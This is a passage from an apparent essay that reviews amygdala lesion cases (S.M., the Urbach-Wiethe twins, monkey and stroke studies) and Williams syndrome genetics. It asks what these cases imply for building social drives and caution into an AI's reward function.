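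Strangers have robbed S.M. at knifepoint and at gunpoint, and she nearly died in an act of domestic violence. She remembers being upset and angry at the time but not afraid. She has no criminal convictions. She lives in a poor area with a lot of crime, which must explain some of these incidents, but Feinstein and colleagues also think she is bad at noticing danger and learning to avoid it.

S.M. did not fear snakes, so "social threat" was too narrow a description of her deficit. She seemed to lack fear of anything in the outside world, human or not.

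### Where S.M. looked

In 2005 Adolphs and colleagues discovered why S.M. misread fearful faces. She did not look at the eyes, which reveal fear more than any other part of the face. When the researchers told her to look at them, she recognised fear normally. Adolphs called this "a radical rethink of amygdala function" in a news article on BioEd Online.

Kennedy and Adolphs (2010), in *Impaired fixation to eyes following amygdala damage arises from abnormal bottom-up attention*, tracked S.M.'s gaze more closely as she and five women of about her age looked at 50 smiling faces. The eye region took up 22 per cent of each face, so a person looking at random would spend about that share of the time on it. The other women spent 64 per cent of their time there, and S.M. spent 26 per cent. The difference was largest at the first glance, which landed on the eyes in 74 per cent of trials for the other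 women and 15 per cent for S.M. On later glances the difference was no longer statistically reliable.

In a second experiment, participants saw only a small patch of the face, which moved with their gaze. S.M. now looked at the eyes as much as the other participants did. With the rest of the face hidden, nothing in her peripheral vision could attract her gaze, so she had to decide where to look. She evidently knew that eyes were worth finding, but they did not draw her gaze automatically, as they do other people's.

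These faces were smiling, so the pull on attention does not depend on threat. If the amygdala's job is to direct attention, a machine with S.M.'s fault would need a change in where it points its camera, and adding a term to its reward function might not help. So even if the amygdala is innate, its counterpart in a machine may not be a reward term.

Reward may be involved in another way. *Amygdala lesions in rhesus macaques decrease attention to threat* reports that four monkeys with amygdala lesions still preferred looking at eyes, but much less than normal. The researchers suggested that the amygdala may attach value to features such as the eyes, and noted that monkeys will give up juice to look at pictures that carry social information. Eyes might then attract attention because they have value. S.M.'s eye movements do not distinguish between these two explanations.

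The problem is also narrower than a general failure to recognise fear, because S.M. and a second patient, A.P., recognised fear from people's postures and movements. About half of the reported patients with amygdala damage recognise fear normally even in faces, according to *Evidence for mirror systems in emotions*.

### Panic without an amygdala

In 2011, Feinstein and colleagues argued that S.M. could still perceive what was in front of her and that her brainstem and hypothalamus could still produce a state of fear. In their view, the lesion had cut the link between her perception and these regions. They predicted that a threat arising inside the body might not need that link and could still frighten her.

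The psychiatrist John Wemmie expected that carbon dioxide would not frighten patients with amygdala damage, because he had found in mice that the amygdala detects the gas and produces fear. He, Feinstein, Buzza and colleagues tested this by giving S.M. and two other patients a single breath of air containing 35 per cent carbon dioxide, which causes a brief feeling of suffocation (*Fear and panic in humans with bilateral amygdala damage*, 2013). All three panicked, gasping and trying to pull off their masks, and afterwards described the feeling as completely new to them. Only three of 12 healthy volunteers panicked, according to the University of Iowa's *New study contends different areas of brain responsible for external versus internal* (2013).

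These patients did panic, and a single clear case is enough to refute the claim that people need an amygdala to feel fear. The Psychologist asked whether the patients felt what other people call fear, but noted that S.M. uses the word properly in conversation, and all three behaved like frightened people. The evidence that the amygdala normally restrains panic is weaker. Six of the 15 people panicked, including all three patients, which would happen about 4 per cent of the time if panic struck six people at random. Two of the patients were also identical twins, who may share a tendency to panic for reasons unrelated to their lesions.

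Many healthy volunteers began to sweat and their hearts beat faster as they waited for the gas. The patients stayed calm while they waited, but they still panicked when they inhaled it.

This fits Byrnes's division of the brain fairly well. The lesion would spare an innate alarm in the Steering Subsystem but destroy the learned predictors that he places in or near the amygdala. But Byrnes also proposes an innate brainstem detector for skittering spiders, and S.M., whose brainstem is intact, wanted to touch a tarantula. He could reply that the detector still worked, since the animals clearly excited her and held her attention, and that the amygdala normally helps turn such excitement into avoidance. That would give the amygdala a larger role in innate fear than it has in the simple version of his account.

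### Identical twins with the same damage

The other two patients in the carbon dioxide study were A.M. and B.G., German identical twins with Urbach-Wiethe disease. *Amygdala Lesions Reduce Anxiety-like Behavior in a Human Benzodiazepine-Sensitive Approach–Avoidance Conflict Test* reports that calcium deposits fill the whole basolateral part of the amygdala, and most of the rest of it, in both women. Identical twins meet the assumption of universality better than any other pair of people could.

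Yet Becker and colleagues reported in 2012 that A.M. recognised fearful faces, startled more when she saw frightening scenes, as healthy people do, and had a social network of normal size, whereas B.G. showed none of these. When A.M. saw fearful faces in a scanner, areas of her premotor and parietal cortex responded unusually strongly. Because the same areas are active when people watch and imitate others, Becker and colleagues suggested that these areas had taken over some of the amygdala's functions. Such compensation would make a normal score misleading, although observing this activity in one person does not show that it causes her good performance.

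In *Panic Anxiety in Humans with Bilateral Amygdala Lesions* (2016), Khalsa, Feinstein and colleagues later injected the twins with isoproterenol, a drug similar to adrenaline that makes the heart race and the breath feel short. B.G. panicked, rating her breathlessness 10 out of 10 and her sense of choking 8. A.M. became anxious but did not panic, and rated both sensations 0. Four of 15 healthy women panicked, so it was not unusual that A.M. didn't, but it was unusual that she felt no breathlessness, because all 15 healthy women felt some.

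A.M. therefore does better than her sister with fearful faces, and B.G. responds more to bodily alarm signals. If they were unrelated patients with different lesions, a neuropsychologist might report a double dissociation and propose two components. But scans show the same lesion in both women, and Malharin and colleagues similarly found that equal amounts of random damage to copies of one network produced opposite deficits. B.G.'s major epileptic seizure at the age of 12 may partly explain the difference, since A.M. has never had one. Scans also cannot reveal every difference in the remaining brain tissue.

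Findings that the twins share are better evidence about the missing tissue. In *Impaired threat prioritisation after selective bilateral amygdala lesions*, Bach, Hurlemann and Dolan (2015) asked them to find one face in a crowd of faces. The 16 comparison participants found angry faces faster than happy ones, while the twins found happy faces faster. In an earlier experiment, *Unimpaired discrimination of fearful prosody after amygdala lesion*, Bach, Hurlemann and Dolan (2013) found that both twins recognised emotions in voices normally and distinguished fearful from neutral speech better than healthy people did. If the missing tissue were a general detector of social threat, its loss should have impaired the recognition of threat in voices as well as in faces.

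### Damage to one part of the amygdala

Anatomists divide the amygdala into several groups of cells. The basolateral group receives information from the cortex and learns what predicts good and bad events. The central group sends signals to the brainstem that produce freezing, startle and a racing heart. S.M. lost both groups. A few people in South Africa also have Urbach-Wiethe disease, but their damage is confined to the basolateral group.

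Terburg and colleagues tested five of these patients in 2012. The patients looked at the eyes of fearful faces for longer than healthy people did and recognised fear better, whereas S.M. looked for less time and recognised fear worse. The researchers concluded that the basolateral amygdala normally restrains the rest of the brain's system for detecting threats, so losing it makes a person more vigilant.

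*The Basolateral Amygdala Is Essential for Rapid Escape* (Terburg, Scheggia and colleagues, 2018) compared the patients with rats whose basolateral amygdala had been temporarily silenced. When faced with a threat they could escape, the patients startled more than healthy people, and the rats froze more and escaped less than other rats. The region seems to help animals act on fear when action is useful. *The Basolateral Amygdalae and Frontotemporal Network Functions for Threat Perception* (Hortensius, Terburg and colleagues, 2017) reports brain scans of five patients and 12 healthy people viewing threats. The patients had less activity at the tip of the temporal lobe and more in the prefrontal cortex, so the damage had changed activity in regions outside the lesion.

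The evidence on kindness is harder to interpret. In 2013 van Honk and colleagues had patients with this damage play a trust game, in which a player can give money to a stranger, the sum grows, and the stranger decides how much to return. The patients gave nearly twice as much as healthy players, although they did not expect more in return or judge people to be more trustworthy. But a 2026 review, *The Amygdala and Politics*, describes research in which such patients were less generous than healthy people, and their generosity fell faster as the recipient became less close to them (steeper social discounting).

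Psychologists usually describe social discounting with the formula

amount given = *V* / (1 + *k* × *N*)

Here *N* is the recipient's place on a list of the 100 people closest to the giver, *V* is roughly what the closest person would receive, and *k* sets how quickly generosity falls as *N* rises. In an invented example, someone with a *V* of 80 and a *k* of 0.02 gives 78 to the closest person and 27 to the hundredth. Raising *k* to 0.05 lowers the closest person's gift only slightly, to 76, but halves the hundredth person's to 13.

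Perhaps the patients invest freely with strangers because they do not calculate the likely return, and give little to strangers because distant people matter less to them. That explanation fits both results, but someone could have invented another if the results had been reversed. The studies also rely largely on the same few patients. An engineer trying to derive a concern term from these studies could reasonably conclude either that basolateral damage increases generosity or that it reduces it.

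The contrast with S.M. is clearer, and it shows how much depends on the amount of tissue a lesion removes. If one part of the amygdala drives vigilance and another restrains it, a lesion that destroys the whole amygdala cannot reveal their opposed roles. The twins lie somewhere in between. *Acceleration of inferred neural responses to oddball targets* describes an anatomist's assessment that small pieces of B.G.'s central group survive, so a few cubic millimetres of tissue may explain some of the differences between famous patients.

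### Damage in infancy and in adulthood

Surgeons can give monkeys the same lesion at different ages, which no researcher can do with people. *Altered Amygdala Development and Fear Processing in Prematurely Born Infants* summarises the results of several such experiments:

| Age at lesion | Fear of threatening objects | Fear of other monkeys |
|---|---|---|
| Newborn | Less than normal | More than normal |
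| Adult | Less than normal | No sign of fear |

Monkeys whose amygdalas were lesioned at two weeks old grimaced and screamed more than others when they met another monkey. This counts against the idea that the amygdala simply detects social threat, because removing it at any age should then have made monkeys bolder with each other. Bauman and colleagues, who ran some of the newborn experiments, concluded that the amygdala may not be essential to social behaviour and influences it indirectly, by helping an animal identify danger.

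Amygdala damage affects newborn and adult monkeys differently, which should not happen under residual normality, the assumption that the rest of the brain develops normally despite the damage. A monkey that loses its amygdala as a newborn has to learn about other monkeys without it, and what it learns may differ from what an adult already knew before surgery. Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith's simulated networks also had different deficits after early and late damage.

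Switching the region off for a short time can reduce the problem. In *Chemogenetic Inhibition of the Amygdala Modulates Emotional Behavior Expression*, researchers gave infant monkeys a drug that temporarily silenced the amygdala. The infants looked more at the mouths of unfamiliar monkeys and spent more time watching videos of snakes and spiders. Their brains had little opportunity to reorganise, so the subtraction assumption is safer here than in patients with amygdala damage.

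Kazama and Bachevalier (2013), in *Effects of Selective Neonatal Amygdala Damage on Concurrent Discrimination Learning*, compared five monkeys that had lost the amygdala at one to two weeks of age with four that had undergone sham surgery. At four and six years old, the lesioned monkeys learned normally which objects concealed food. The next stage of this kind of test examines whether a monkey that has eaten its fill of one food then avoids the objects that conceal that food. Normal monkeys do, but the lesioned monkeys were severely impaired at this.

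These monkeys could still receive a reward and learn from it, but they could not adjust their choices when the reward lost its value. The fault lay in how the learning system used knowledge of rewards, not in a missing term of the reward function. This fits Byrnes's decision to place the amygdala among the parts that learn. *Neonatal lesions of orbital frontal areas 11/13 in monkeys alter goal-directed behavior* reports that monkeys with early damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobe above the eyes, fail the same test. Neither region can therefore support the ability alone.

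Timing may matter for people as well. Patients whose amygdala damage occurs later in life tend to recognise fearful faces normally, while S.M.'s damage came early. Some researchers have inferred that the amygdala is necessary for learning what fear looks like but not for using that knowledge. The 2005 experiment is hard to reconcile with this view, because S.M. recognised fear when she looked at the eyes, so she had learned what fear looks like despite her early damage.

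The evidence that the timing of damage matters is stronger for the prefrontal cortex. In 1999 Anderson and colleagues described two young adults who had suffered prefrontal damage before the age of 16 months. Both had normal intelligence, but they lied, stole, showed little remorse and did not learn from punishment. People who suffer similar damage as adults may also behave badly, but they can usually still explain what they ought to have done. The two young adults could not, and they reasoned about moral problems much as young children do. Although there were only two cases and no two lesions are quite alike, the comparison suggests that people need this region to acquire moral knowledge but can retain much of that knowledge without it.

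A designer studying adults could easily miss a component that matters only during learning. People who lost it late would seem not to need it, but a machine built without it might never develop the ability. Byrnes similarly suggests that an AI may need a little spite during training and none later.

### A disease as a source of lesions

Most of the patients in these studies have the same genetic disease, Urbach-Wiethe disease, which complicates comparing them with monkeys whose amygdalae were damaged surgically. The disease also calcifies the amygdala at very different ages. Staniloiu and Markowitsch (2023), in *How can key findings from patients with Urbach-Wiethe Disease (UWD)*, describe a 19-year-old man with the mutation and no significant calcification so far, while a 14-year-old may already have lost the amygdala on both sides. According to *Attentional bias towards and away from fearful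 faces*, one such patient, S.F., could not classify fearful faces, but a fearful face shown for a tenth of a second still attracted the teenager's attention.

Researchers therefore seldom know how old a patient was when the amygdala stopped working, or how long the rest of the brain had to adapt while the amygdala was failing. They also cannot be sure that the mutation affects behaviour only through the amygdala. Carriers such as the 19-year-old man could help test this, because any unusual behaviour he shares with S.M. cannot come from calcium deposits, which he does not have.

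### Strokes that follow blood vessels

Strokes are common, so instead of relying on a few rare patients, researchers can scan hundreds of stroke patients and test whether damage at each point in the brain goes with a particular deficit. But a stroke cuts off a blood vessel, and tissue that shares a vessel tends to die together, which can make it hard to tell which damaged area caused the deficit.

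Suppose that an ability depends on area A, and damage to any part of A destroys it. Of thirty patients who have lost the ability, ten have damage to the front of A, ten to the middle and ten to the back. Because of how the blood vessels run, all thirty also have damage to a neighbouring area, B. A point-by-point analysis shows that each part of A was damaged in a third of the patients and B in all of them, so it wrongly identifies B, which has nothing to do with the ability.

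Mah, Husain and colleagues (2014), in *Human brain lesion-deficit inference remapped*, used scans of 581 stroke patients to measure how far lesion analysis misplaces a function. For each of 90,469 points in the brain, they treated the point as essential to an imaginary ability, labelled every patient with damage there as impaired, and ran the standard analysis to see where it placed the ability. The analysis misplaced the ability by 15.7 millimetres on average, and the errors followed the branching of the arteries. The amygdala is about two centimetres long, so an error of that size could place one of its functions outside it. Adding more patients does not correct the error, because they have the same arteries.

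Mah and colleagues also simulated a deficit caused by damage to either of two separate areas, and the standard method placed it mostly between them, in a different lobe. A method that uses the whole pattern of damage in each patient found both areas, and it predicted the deficit in unseen patients with a sensitivity of 80 per cent and a specificity of 97 per cent. It needs hundreds or thousands of cases, and Mah and colleagues do not claim that it will always work. Later researchers reduced the displacement by including the pattern of the arteries in their maps, as *Evaluating the granularity and statistical structure of lesions and behaviour* describes. But no method can map tissue that strokes rarely damage. Among the 522 young patients in *Lesion locations are associated with cognitive impairment after ischemic stroke*, published in December 2025, damage outside the territory of the middle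 cerebral artery was often too rare to analyse.

Urbach-Wiethe disease damages the brain in a regular pattern, though not one set by the arteries. It tends to affect the amygdala and the tissue around it, and S.M. has minor damage to the neighbouring entorhinal cortex. Studying more patients with the same disease might only repeat any error this pattern causes. Agreement between lesions with different causes is much stronger evidence, because a disease, surgery and a silencing drug are unlikely to share a bias.

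### Losses that recur across lesions

Reduced wariness of dangerous things passes that test. S.M. reached for the tarantula. Monkeys fear threatening objects less whether they lost the amygdala as newborns or as adults, and infant monkeys with a silenced amygdala watched snakes and spiders for longer. S.F. reported less fear than ten healthy people. The twins behaved less anxiously than 17 healthy women on a task that set a reward against a risk. The patients with basolateral damage are the main exception, possibly because their central group is intact. Together these results are good evidence that the whole amygdala is necessary for normal caution towards external threats.

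These cases also separate caution from the alarm it normally triggers. The carbon dioxide study shows that the alarm works without the amygdala, and the patients' calm before the gas arrived shows that they could barely foresee it. An engineer copying this arrangement would write a penalty for harm into the reward function and let the machine learn what predicts harm and direct its attention accordingly. Removing the amygdala corresponds to disabling that learning and control of attention while keeping the penalty.

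We can infer much less from the lesions about concern for others. S.M. has the same fear deficits that researchers report in psychopathic offenders, but she appears in police files as a victim. *What can we learn about emotion by studying psychopathy?* includes a table showing this overlap in fear deficits for amygdala patients in general. Her case is good evidence that a person can lose nearly all fear of external threats without becoming a predator. This counts against any design that relies on an AI learning fear first in order to become considerate.

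## Williams syndrome: one deletion, many effects

In people with Williams syndrome, nearly every cell in the body lacks one copy of the same genes, but no part of the brain is missing. The deletion has many effects besides friendliness towards strangers, the seemingly specific trait that attracts engineers, so it is much less like damage to one component than it first appears.

### What else the deletion does

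In about 95 per cent of cases the deletion covers the same stretch of chromosome 7, around 1.5 million DNA letters long, and in another 4 per cent it is 1.8 million letters long. *Modeling Williams syndrome from a neurodevelopmental perspective* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of deleted genes at 26 to 28, while *WBSCR Locus*, a 2025 review, puts it at 24 for the usual deletion and 26 for the longer one. Two neighbouring genes at one end of the stretch, GTF2I and GTF2IRD1, have the strongest ties to sociability. Both code for transcription factors, proteins that control how much a cell uses other genes.

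ELN is the only gene in the deleted stretch with an established link to a single trait, according to Kopp's doctoral thesis, *Determining the Genetic Contributions of the Williams Syndrome Critical Region to Behavior* (2019). It codes for elastin, which lets arteries stretch, and people with one working copy tend to develop narrowed arteries near the heart. The blood vessel problems may extend to the brain. *A Del(5Ncf1-Fkbp6) mouse model of Williams syndrome* (November 2025) reports that mice with a slightly longer deletion have abnormal blood vessels there too, and that they behave abnormally. Some of the behaviour could therefore begin with the blood supply.

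Nearly everyone with Williams syndrome has the same deletion, but their IQs range from 40 to 100, with an average between 50 and 60. Their brains are 10 to 15 per cent smaller than average, with further reductions in areas that handle visual space. Many have attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), anxiety or a specific phobia, and some find ordinary sounds unbearably loud. They make friends easily but struggle to keep them, probably in part because they stand too close and share few interests with other children their age. The May 2026 review *Autistic Traits, Pragmatic Difficulties, and Adaptive Outcomes in Williams Syndrome* adds that some people with the syndrome have communication difficulties that overlap with the criteria for autism.

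Any of these effects could change how a child behaves towards a stranger. A child with poor attention may miss a warning look, one who judges distance badly may stand too close, and one who reasons poorly may not wonder why a stranger is offering her a lift. All of them would look friendly or incautious, even if their social drive were normal.

### One child, two comparison groups

A dissociation requires some ability to be spared. Someone with an IQ of 55 scores below average on nearly every test, so by the usual standard almost no ability counts as spared. Researchers therefore often compare people who have Williams syndrome to younger children of the same mental age, which is the age at which an average child does equally well on an intelligence test.

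Anna is an invented ten-year-old with Williams syndrome and a mental age of five. The table shows the gaps between her and both groups in standard deviations. All the figures are illustrative.

| Test | Anna | Ten-year-olds, average (standard deviation) | Gap | Five-year-olds, average (standard deviation) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising faces | 33 | 42 (5) | −1.8 | 30 (5) | +0.6 |
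| Vocabulary | 60 | 80 (10) | −2.0 | 50 (10) | +1.0 |
| Copying block patterns | 6 | 30 (6) | −4.0 | 14 (4) | −2.0 |
| Approaching strangers | 9 | 3 (2) | +3.0 | 5 (2) | +2.0 |

If scores more than 1.64 standard deviations below average count as impaired, Anna is impaired at faces, vocabulary and blocks compared with children her own age. Based on the same answers, she is impaired only at blocks compared with five-year-olds, and a researcher would report a spatial deficit with spared language and face recognition.

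Neither comparison is quite fair. The ten-year-olds are far more intelligent than Anna, and the five-year-olds have had half as many years of looking at faces and listening to people talk. Anna's respectable face score might come from her five extra years of practice and hide a real weakness. Mental age is also an average over different abilities. Her vocabulary is close to a seven-year-old's, and her skill with blocks is close to a three-year-old's. Matching her with other children on vocabulary would make her block-copying look worse, while matching on block skill would make her vocabulary look like a special talent.

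A comparison with Down syndrome avoids some of this, because children with Down syndrome also have intellectual disability, so researchers can match the two groups on both age and mental age. Dai, Bellugi and colleagues (2009), in *Is It Williams Syndrome?*, describe an observation of eight three-year-olds with Williams syndrome, whose mental age was about 16 months, and eight matched children with Down syndrome. The children with Williams syndrome spent less time far from the adults in the room and held eye contact with an unfamiliar experimenter for longer. Low intelligence cannot explain that difference, since both groups had it. But Down syndrome has its own profile, so the comparison cannot show which group is unusual.

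### Number and language at two ages

In 1999 the psychologist Steven Pinker described Williams syndrome and specific language impairment as a genetic double dissociation. In his view, faulty genes impaired intelligence but spared grammar in Williams syndrome, and did the reverse in specific language impairment. A designer who concludes from Williams syndrome that sociability is an innate part separate from caution or intelligence makes the same inference.

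Annette Karmiloff-Smith, who questioned residual normality in her work with Thomas on simulated networks, thought the inference failed because it relied on adults. In *Development itself is the key to understanding developmental disorders* (1998), she argued that a brain region may start out only somewhat better suited to one kind of input and become dedicated to it through years of use. A small early difference could then grow into what looks like a missing module.

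Karmiloff-Smith and her colleagues tested this by studying the same abilities in infants. *Elementary, my dear Watson, the clue is in the genes* (Karmiloff-Smith, 2001) describes the experiments, which Paterson and colleagues had published in 1999. To test number, they showed infants pairs of pictures on two screens, with two objects in each picture, until the infants were used to them. Then one screen showed three objects. Typical infants look longer at the changed picture. Infants with Williams syndrome did too, but infants with Down syndrome of the same age and mental age did not. The team also tested how well infants understood words.

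| | Infants | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Only those with Williams syndrome notice the change | Those with Down syndrome do better at arithmetic |
| Language | Both groups are equally delayed | Those with Williams syndrome do clearly better |

Infants with Williams syndrome have impaired language and an intact sense of number, the opposite of what adult scores alone would suggest.

The language result is more persuasive than the number result, because understanding words is plainly part of adult language use. Noticing three objects instead of two may have little to do with adding up a bill, so the reversal in number might come from comparing two different abilities. The infants and adults were also different people, and ruling out differences between the samples would require following the same children for twenty years. Even so, the results make an adult profile poor evidence about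 what the genes initially produced.

Karmiloff-Smith looked for the early difference in more basic processes, and her group found that infants with Williams syndrome plan eye movements atypically. Such an infant takes in different things from the same room than other infants do. If she also spends more time looking at people, she will get more practice with faces and speech than with blocks. Her sociability and eye movements together could explain part of the adult profile, though no experiment has separated their contributions.

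### Normal scores for faces

Face recognition was the strongest candidate for a spared ability. In the Benton test, people see a photograph of a face and pick out the three of six other photographs that show the same person. Children and adults with Williams syndrome tend to score in the normal range on this test, and they also do well at remembering faces. The same people score at the bottom of the scale when they have to match the slant of a line. Ursula Bellugi and others concluded in the 1990s that the syndrome leaves a face-processing module intact.

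Karmiloff-Smith separated the test items that could be solved from one feature, such as the shape of the eyes, from those that required attention to the configuration, or how the features are arranged. People with Williams syndrome did as well as the comparison group on the first kind and scored at chance on the second. Most people find an upside-down face much harder to recognise because turning it over disrupts the configuration, but people with Williams syndrome recognised faces equally well either way. Their brains also responded in the same way to human faces, monkey faces and cars, while other people's brains responded differently to each. On this evidence, their normal scores result from compensation.

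But her own later results were less stark. Adults with the syndrome could notice changes in configuration, but more slowly and less accurately than ordinary adults. Infants with the syndrome noticed changes in both features and configuration, and looked more at the features when they could choose. A defender of the intact module could reply that people with the syndrome have the ability and simply use it less, much as S.M. could recognise fear once someone told her to look at the eyes. And because the adult experiment compared people who had low IQs with ordinary adults, some of the gap may reflect general ability. These results are therefore better evidence of a difference in processing than of a missing part.

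The dispute matters more to a designer than its outcome does, because a machine that matches people on a test of social perception could also be relying on a surface feature that happens to work on the test.

### Why children with the syndrome approach strangers

Researchers have proposed at least four explanations of the friendliness itself. Imagine a girl with the syndrome who sees a stranger on a park bench and runs over to talk. Perhaps she finds company more rewarding than other children do. Perhaps she wants company no more than they do, but cannot hold herself back. She might not see the stranger as a possible threat, or his face might simply hold her attention. Each explanation makes other predictions about her, and points to a different part of a machine:

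| Explanation | What else should be true of her | Counterpart in a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger social reward | She works harder for company than for other treats, and learns more from a smile than from a tick on a screen | The weight on a social reward term |
| Weaker inhibition | She also grabs toys and food, and making her wait reduces the approaching | The check on an action before the machine carries it out |
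| Altered threat response | She goes up to an angry-looking stranger as readily as a cheerful one, but does not work unusually hard for time with a friend | The learned prediction of harm |
| Attention to faces | She also stares at photographs, and a stranger whose face is hidden interests her less | The control of attention |

Only the first of these is a change to a reward function, and some evidence supports it. *Social feedback enhances learning in Williams syndrome* (2023) reports the effect named in its title, as the reward account predicts. But the attention account could also explain this effect, because a child who watches faces closely will take in more social feedback.

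Weaker inhibition fits the high rate of ADHD in Williams syndrome. But people with an extra copy of the same stretch of chromosome 7 also often have ADHD, and they tend to have social phobia and autism. If poor self-control were enough to produce the friendliness seen in Williams syndrome, they should be friendly too. Weaker inhibition only in social situations could still be the cause, but that explanation is harder to distinguish from the others.

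People with Williams syndrome have little social anxiety but a great deal of other anxiety, including phobias, which suggests an altered threat response. Studies of healthy people also support this. *Cognitive-behavioral phenotypes of Williams syndrome are associated with genetic variation*, a 2014 study, linked common variants of GTF2I to low social anxiety combined with more difficulty in conversation. Scans of people with the syndrome also show differences in the connections between the amygdala and the prefrontal cortex. But if the amygdala were simply underactive, they would probably resemble S.M., who was not afraid of snakes either. The change must therefore affect responses to people differently from responses to other dangers.

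The longer eye contact in the comparison with Down syndrome fits the attention account, but a child who enjoys company would also hold eye contact longer. Requiring the girl to press a button fifty times before the stranger appears would separate the explanations better than watching her run to the bench. If she kept pressing, that would favour social reward, especially if she would not do the same for a toy.

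None of these accounts covers concern for other people, although people with Williams syndrome are known for reacting strongly when someone is upset. *Unaltered empathy-related behaviors in Williams–Beuren syndrome mouse models* (So, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether losing the genes itself increases this kind of response. A mouse that watches another mouse receive electric shocks freezes, as if it had received them itself. Mice that lacked either half of the stretch froze about as much as their normal littermates, and spent about as long grooming and touching a partner that had just received shocks. Earlier work had found that mice lacking the half that contains Gtf2i are unusually sociable, so losing that half apparently increases sociability without increasing concern.

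So and colleagues suggest that people with the syndrome may seem more empathetic because they are less inhibited about showing empathy. The samples were small, with as few as nine normal mice in one of the freezing comparisons, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. It also did not include mice with the full deletion. Still, the result fits Byrnes's proposal that the drive to interact with people is separate from the reward for their happiness, and it gives designers no reason to expect that strengthening a machine's drive to interact with people would make it kinder.

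### A girl who kept GTF2I

Researchers try to connect genes with traits by studying the rare people whose deletions are shorter than usual, but they have drawn wrong conclusions this way. In the 1990s, geneticists studied a family in which some members lacked only ELN and a neighbouring gene, LIMK1, and had trouble with spatial tasks. Because the brain uses LIMK1, they concluded that its loss caused the spatial deficit in Williams syndrome, and newspapers announced a gene for spatial cognition. Karmiloff-Smith and her colleagues then examined four more people who lacked both genes, and none had a spatial weakness like the one in Williams syndrome. One was an engineering student, and another was an eight-year-old girl of well above average intelligence who lacked 13 of the 17 genes then known in the region.

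LIMK1 may still contribute. Chen and colleagues cite a family in which ten members had a small deletion that included LIMK1, and eight of them had difficulty with spatial construction. But the eight-year-old's case suggested that the genes with the largest effects on the mind were among the few she had kept.

Dai and colleagues describe a girl with nearly the opposite arrangement. Her deletion removed almost all of the usual stretch, including GTF2IRD1, but ended just before GTF2I. She had the heart defects, small stature and facial features of Williams syndrome. She was also bad at building with blocks, scoring 4 and 3 on two construction tests where the average child scores 10. But her IQ was 78, at least 19 points above the usual average for the syndrome, and she learned to talk on time.

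She was not drawn to strangers. Her parents' ratings of how readily she approached them were 2.4 standard deviations below those of other children with the syndrome at age two and a half, and 3.2 below at age four. When researchers observed her with an unfamiliar adult, she kept her distance more than the eight other children with Williams syndrome did, by about eight standard deviations. With only eight children for comparison, that figure is very imprecise, but chance is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Dai and colleagues inferred that losing GTF2I contributes to the friendliness typical of the syndrome, and that losing GTF2IRD1 contributes to the facial features and the trouble with construction.

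Her higher IQ offers another explanation. A child who understands more about strangers may be warier of them, so GTF2I might affect friendliness only through intelligence. Dai and colleagues checked for this in 20 children and adolescents with the usual deletion and found no correlation between IQ and approaching strangers (*r* = 0.03). But with such a small sample, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere between about −0.4 and 0.5. The highest IQ in that group was 66, so the result is weak evidence about someone with an IQ of 78. People with the full deletion and an IQ near 100 would make a better test, because if they also run up to strangers, intelligence is not the explanation.

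The deletion also leaves much unexplained. Kopp sequenced the protein-coding DNA of 85 people with the syndrome and found that variation in their remaining copies of the deleted genes accounted for little of the difference in their social behaviour. As a group, they had several kinds of social difficulty, but their motivation to be with others was intact.

### Mice without Gtf2i

Mice have their own versions of these genes, Gtf2i and Gtf2ird1, which experimenters can remove one at a time. *Consistent hypersocial behavior in mice carrying a deletion of Gtf2i* (Martin, Iceberg and Allaf, 2017) reports that losing one copy of Gtf2i is enough to make mice more sociable. Its tests included tasks in which the animals worked for social contact. An extra copy of the gene did not make mice less sociable.

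In 2019, Barak, Zhang and colleagues, in *Neuronal deletion of Gtf2i, associated with Williams syndrome*, removed the gene Gtf2i only from excitatory neurons in the forebrain, which make other neurons more active. The mice became more sociable, but also clumsier and more anxious. They had less myelin, the fatty coating that speeds signals along nerve fibres, and a drug that promotes myelin repair improved their behaviour. A 2025 follow-up, *Gtf2i-encoded transcription factor Tfii-i regulates myelination via Sox10 and Mbp regulatory elements*, traced part of the mechanism to the gene's protein, which acts on stretches of DNA that control two genes involved in making myelin.

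These mice had lost both copies of the gene in the affected neurons, while people with Williams syndrome still have one. The experiment may therefore exaggerate the effect, though the mice with one copy were also unusually sociable. Losing the gene after birth seems to be enough to change behavior. *Deletion of Gtf2i via Systemic Administration of AAV-PHP.eB Virus Increases Social Behavior* reports that using a virus to delete it in newborn or young mice increased sociability, anxiety and restless movement.

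Mutating Gtf2i and its neighbour Gtf2ird1 does not reproduce all the effects of the full deletion in mice, so other genes must contribute. *Gtf2i and Gtf2ird1 mutation are not sufficient to reproduce mouse phenotypes* (Kopp, McCullough and colleagues, 2019) compared mice that had mutations in both genes to mice that lacked the whole stretch of DNA. The mice with the full deletion had problems with social communication, movement and learned fear that the two mutations did not explain. They also had changes in the activity of genes for synapses, the junctions between neurons, that the other mice did not. *Extensive characterization of a Williams syndrome murine model* (2023) reports that mice with the full deletion have stronger social motivation, and that giving them extra Gtf2ird1 does not change it.

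How sociable a mouse seems also depends on the test. Chen and colleagues describe mice missing the half of the stretch that does not contain Gtf2i. These mice took more interest than normal mice in an animal behind a partition, but did not spend more time in a chamber with another mouse. The review's summary table lists them as not hypersociable and the mice with the full deletion as hypersociable. Yet Kopp's thesis reports that mice with the full deletion investigated other mice less than normal mice did. An engineer looking for the genes that raise sociability would first have to choose one of these tests to define it.

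### Genes and reward terms

GTF2I is the gene most like a term in a reward function, but the resemblance is weak. A weight in a reward function scales a single term, whereas losing GTF2I changes sociability along with movement, anxiety and probably intelligence. Its protein is present in nearly every tissue and helps control embryonic development and cell division. In *Neuronal Gtf2i deletion alters mitochondrial and autophagic properties*, Nir Sade, Levy and colleagues (2023) found that deleting the gene also affects the parts of a neuron that supply its energy and the way it recycles worn-out material. If poor myelin makes the mice sociable, the nearest counterpart in a machine is a fault in the connections between its parts, not a change to a term in the reward function.

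Karmiloff-Smith draws a parallel with deafness. In a Costa Rican family, about half the members over eight generations went deaf, usually by the age of thirty. Newspapers reported the discovery of a gene for hearing, but the gene helps organise the fibres that keep cells rigid. The family's version worked well enough everywhere except in the hair cells of the inner ear, which are unusually sensitive to a loss of rigidity. No one would learn how hearing works from the gene's function. Similarly, social behaviour may suffer first from changes in GTF2I because it depends on fast communication between distant brain regions.

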